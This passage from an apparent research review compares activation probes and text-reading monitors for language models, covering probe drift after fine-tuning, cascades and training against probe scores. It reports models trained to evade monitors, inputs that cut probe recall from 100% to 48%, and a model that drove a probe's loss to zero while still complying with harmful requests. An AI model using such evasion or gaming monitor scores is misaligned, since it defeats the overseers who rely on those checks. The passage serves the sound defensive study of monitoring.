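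Combining readings from the last prompt token, the answer and the token after it should protect a monitor when tokens are accidentally missing or unusual. If a response has no line break after the answer, for example, the monitor can still use the other readings. Researchers have tested related combinations, but have not yet tested whether this one provides that protection.

Taking more readings helped only partly against a model trained to evade monitors. McGuinness and colleagues' ordinary probes already averaged their scores over all the generated tokens. Attention probes and combinations of probes from four or eight layers caught more cases, but the model still evaded many of these probes. The readings come from the same network, so one change can affect several at once.

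Combining readings helps a monitor more when they fail for different reasons. In the study of image captions, adding weaker detectors based on output probabilities to stronger ones based on internal signals improved a combined measure of precision and recall by a relative 7.6%. That test measured accuracy on ordinary captions, not resistance to evasion.

Testing on formats absent from the training data is a well-supported way to find a probe's weaknesses, and it can also show that the probe is sturdier than expected. When Simhi and colleagues trained probes with one style of prompt and tested them with others, including one with deliberate typos, accuracy fell by less than 5%. The tests should include the variations that users and models produce, such as long answers, lists, other languages and answers with no final punctuation. Haller and colleagues' findings show that good results on one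 set of changes do not guarantee good results on another.

#### Rechecks after fine-tuning

The drift described above is direct evidence for checking a probe each time the model changes. Jayabahu recommends scoring one fixed direction under every condition and reporting the result beside that of newly trained probes. The same comparison can help to diagnose a monitor after fine-tuning:

| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
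|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal is still readable in the same direction |
| Fails | Works | The signal has moved, so the monitor needs the new probe |
| Fails | Fails | The signal is weaker, absent, or in a form the probe cannot use |

The new probe needs fresh labels, because fine-tuning may change which questions the model answers correctly. Reusing the old labels would train the probe to predict the errors the model made before fine-tuning. The threshold also needs checking, since a shift in all the scores can leave the AUROC unchanged but multiply the false alarms.

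*Train the Model, Not the Reader* offers some evidence that probes can be repaired after a model's activations change. Mapping the changed activations back to the old ones restored the probes' access to the stored information. A simple rotation corrected only about half of the drift, and full recovery required a more general transformation. Such a mapping cannot restore information that the model no longer stores.

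#### Monitor scores in training

If a monitor's score becomes a training target, the model may learn to produce good scores without behaving better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with probes for harmful behaviour. When the researchers kept the probes fixed, the probe-based part of the training loss fell to zero, but the model still complied with many harmful requests.

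Refitting the probes throughout training gave better results. Harmful compliance fell, and in a separate experiment the honesty score of Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. After training, new probes still detected harmfulness with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, close to the values before training.

This is evidence against a complete ban on using probes in training. But the researchers tested the new probes mainly on data like that used to train them, and left open what would happen under stronger optimisation. Some of the less harmful responses were also garbled rather than clear refusals. If a monitor has to provide independent evidence, it is still safer to keep its score out of training. A developer who trains with probes could reserve a second monitor, with its own data, to check the result. The study supports using newly trained probes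 for this, but it did not compare a reserved monitor with one used in training.

#### Monitors that read text

A probe and a monitor that reads text can fail on different inputs. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) compared the two on prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions meant to redirect a model. At a 5% false alarm rate, an input designed to evade the probe cut its recall from 100% to 48%. The same input reduced a text classifier's recall only from 62.5% to 60%.

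The researchers did not test the two monitors together. Their figures imply that an alarm that flagged everything either monitor flagged would have caught at least 60% of these attacks, with a false alarm rate of at most 10%. Neither limit would necessarily hold against an input designed to evade both monitors.

In a cascade, by contrast, the text monitor sees only the cases that the probe sends to it, so it can correct the probe's false alarms but cannot catch what the probe misses. Kramár and colleagues cite a study of misuse detection in which a cascade still achieved most of a language model's performance with little more compute than the probe alone. The results of McKenzie and colleagues on high-stakes conversations also support using a probe as the first stage.

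A cascade is therefore a tested way to save compute, but it gives little protection against responses that evade the probe. To catch any of these, the text monitor would also have to read a random sample of the responses the probe cleared, or all of them where a mistake would be serious. Random sampling would reveal the evasion only after some responses had already passed through.

Text monitors also have weaknesses. They have less to read when a model solves a problem without written reasoning, and Kramár and colleagues cite work in which probes defended against requests hidden in ciphers better than language models did.
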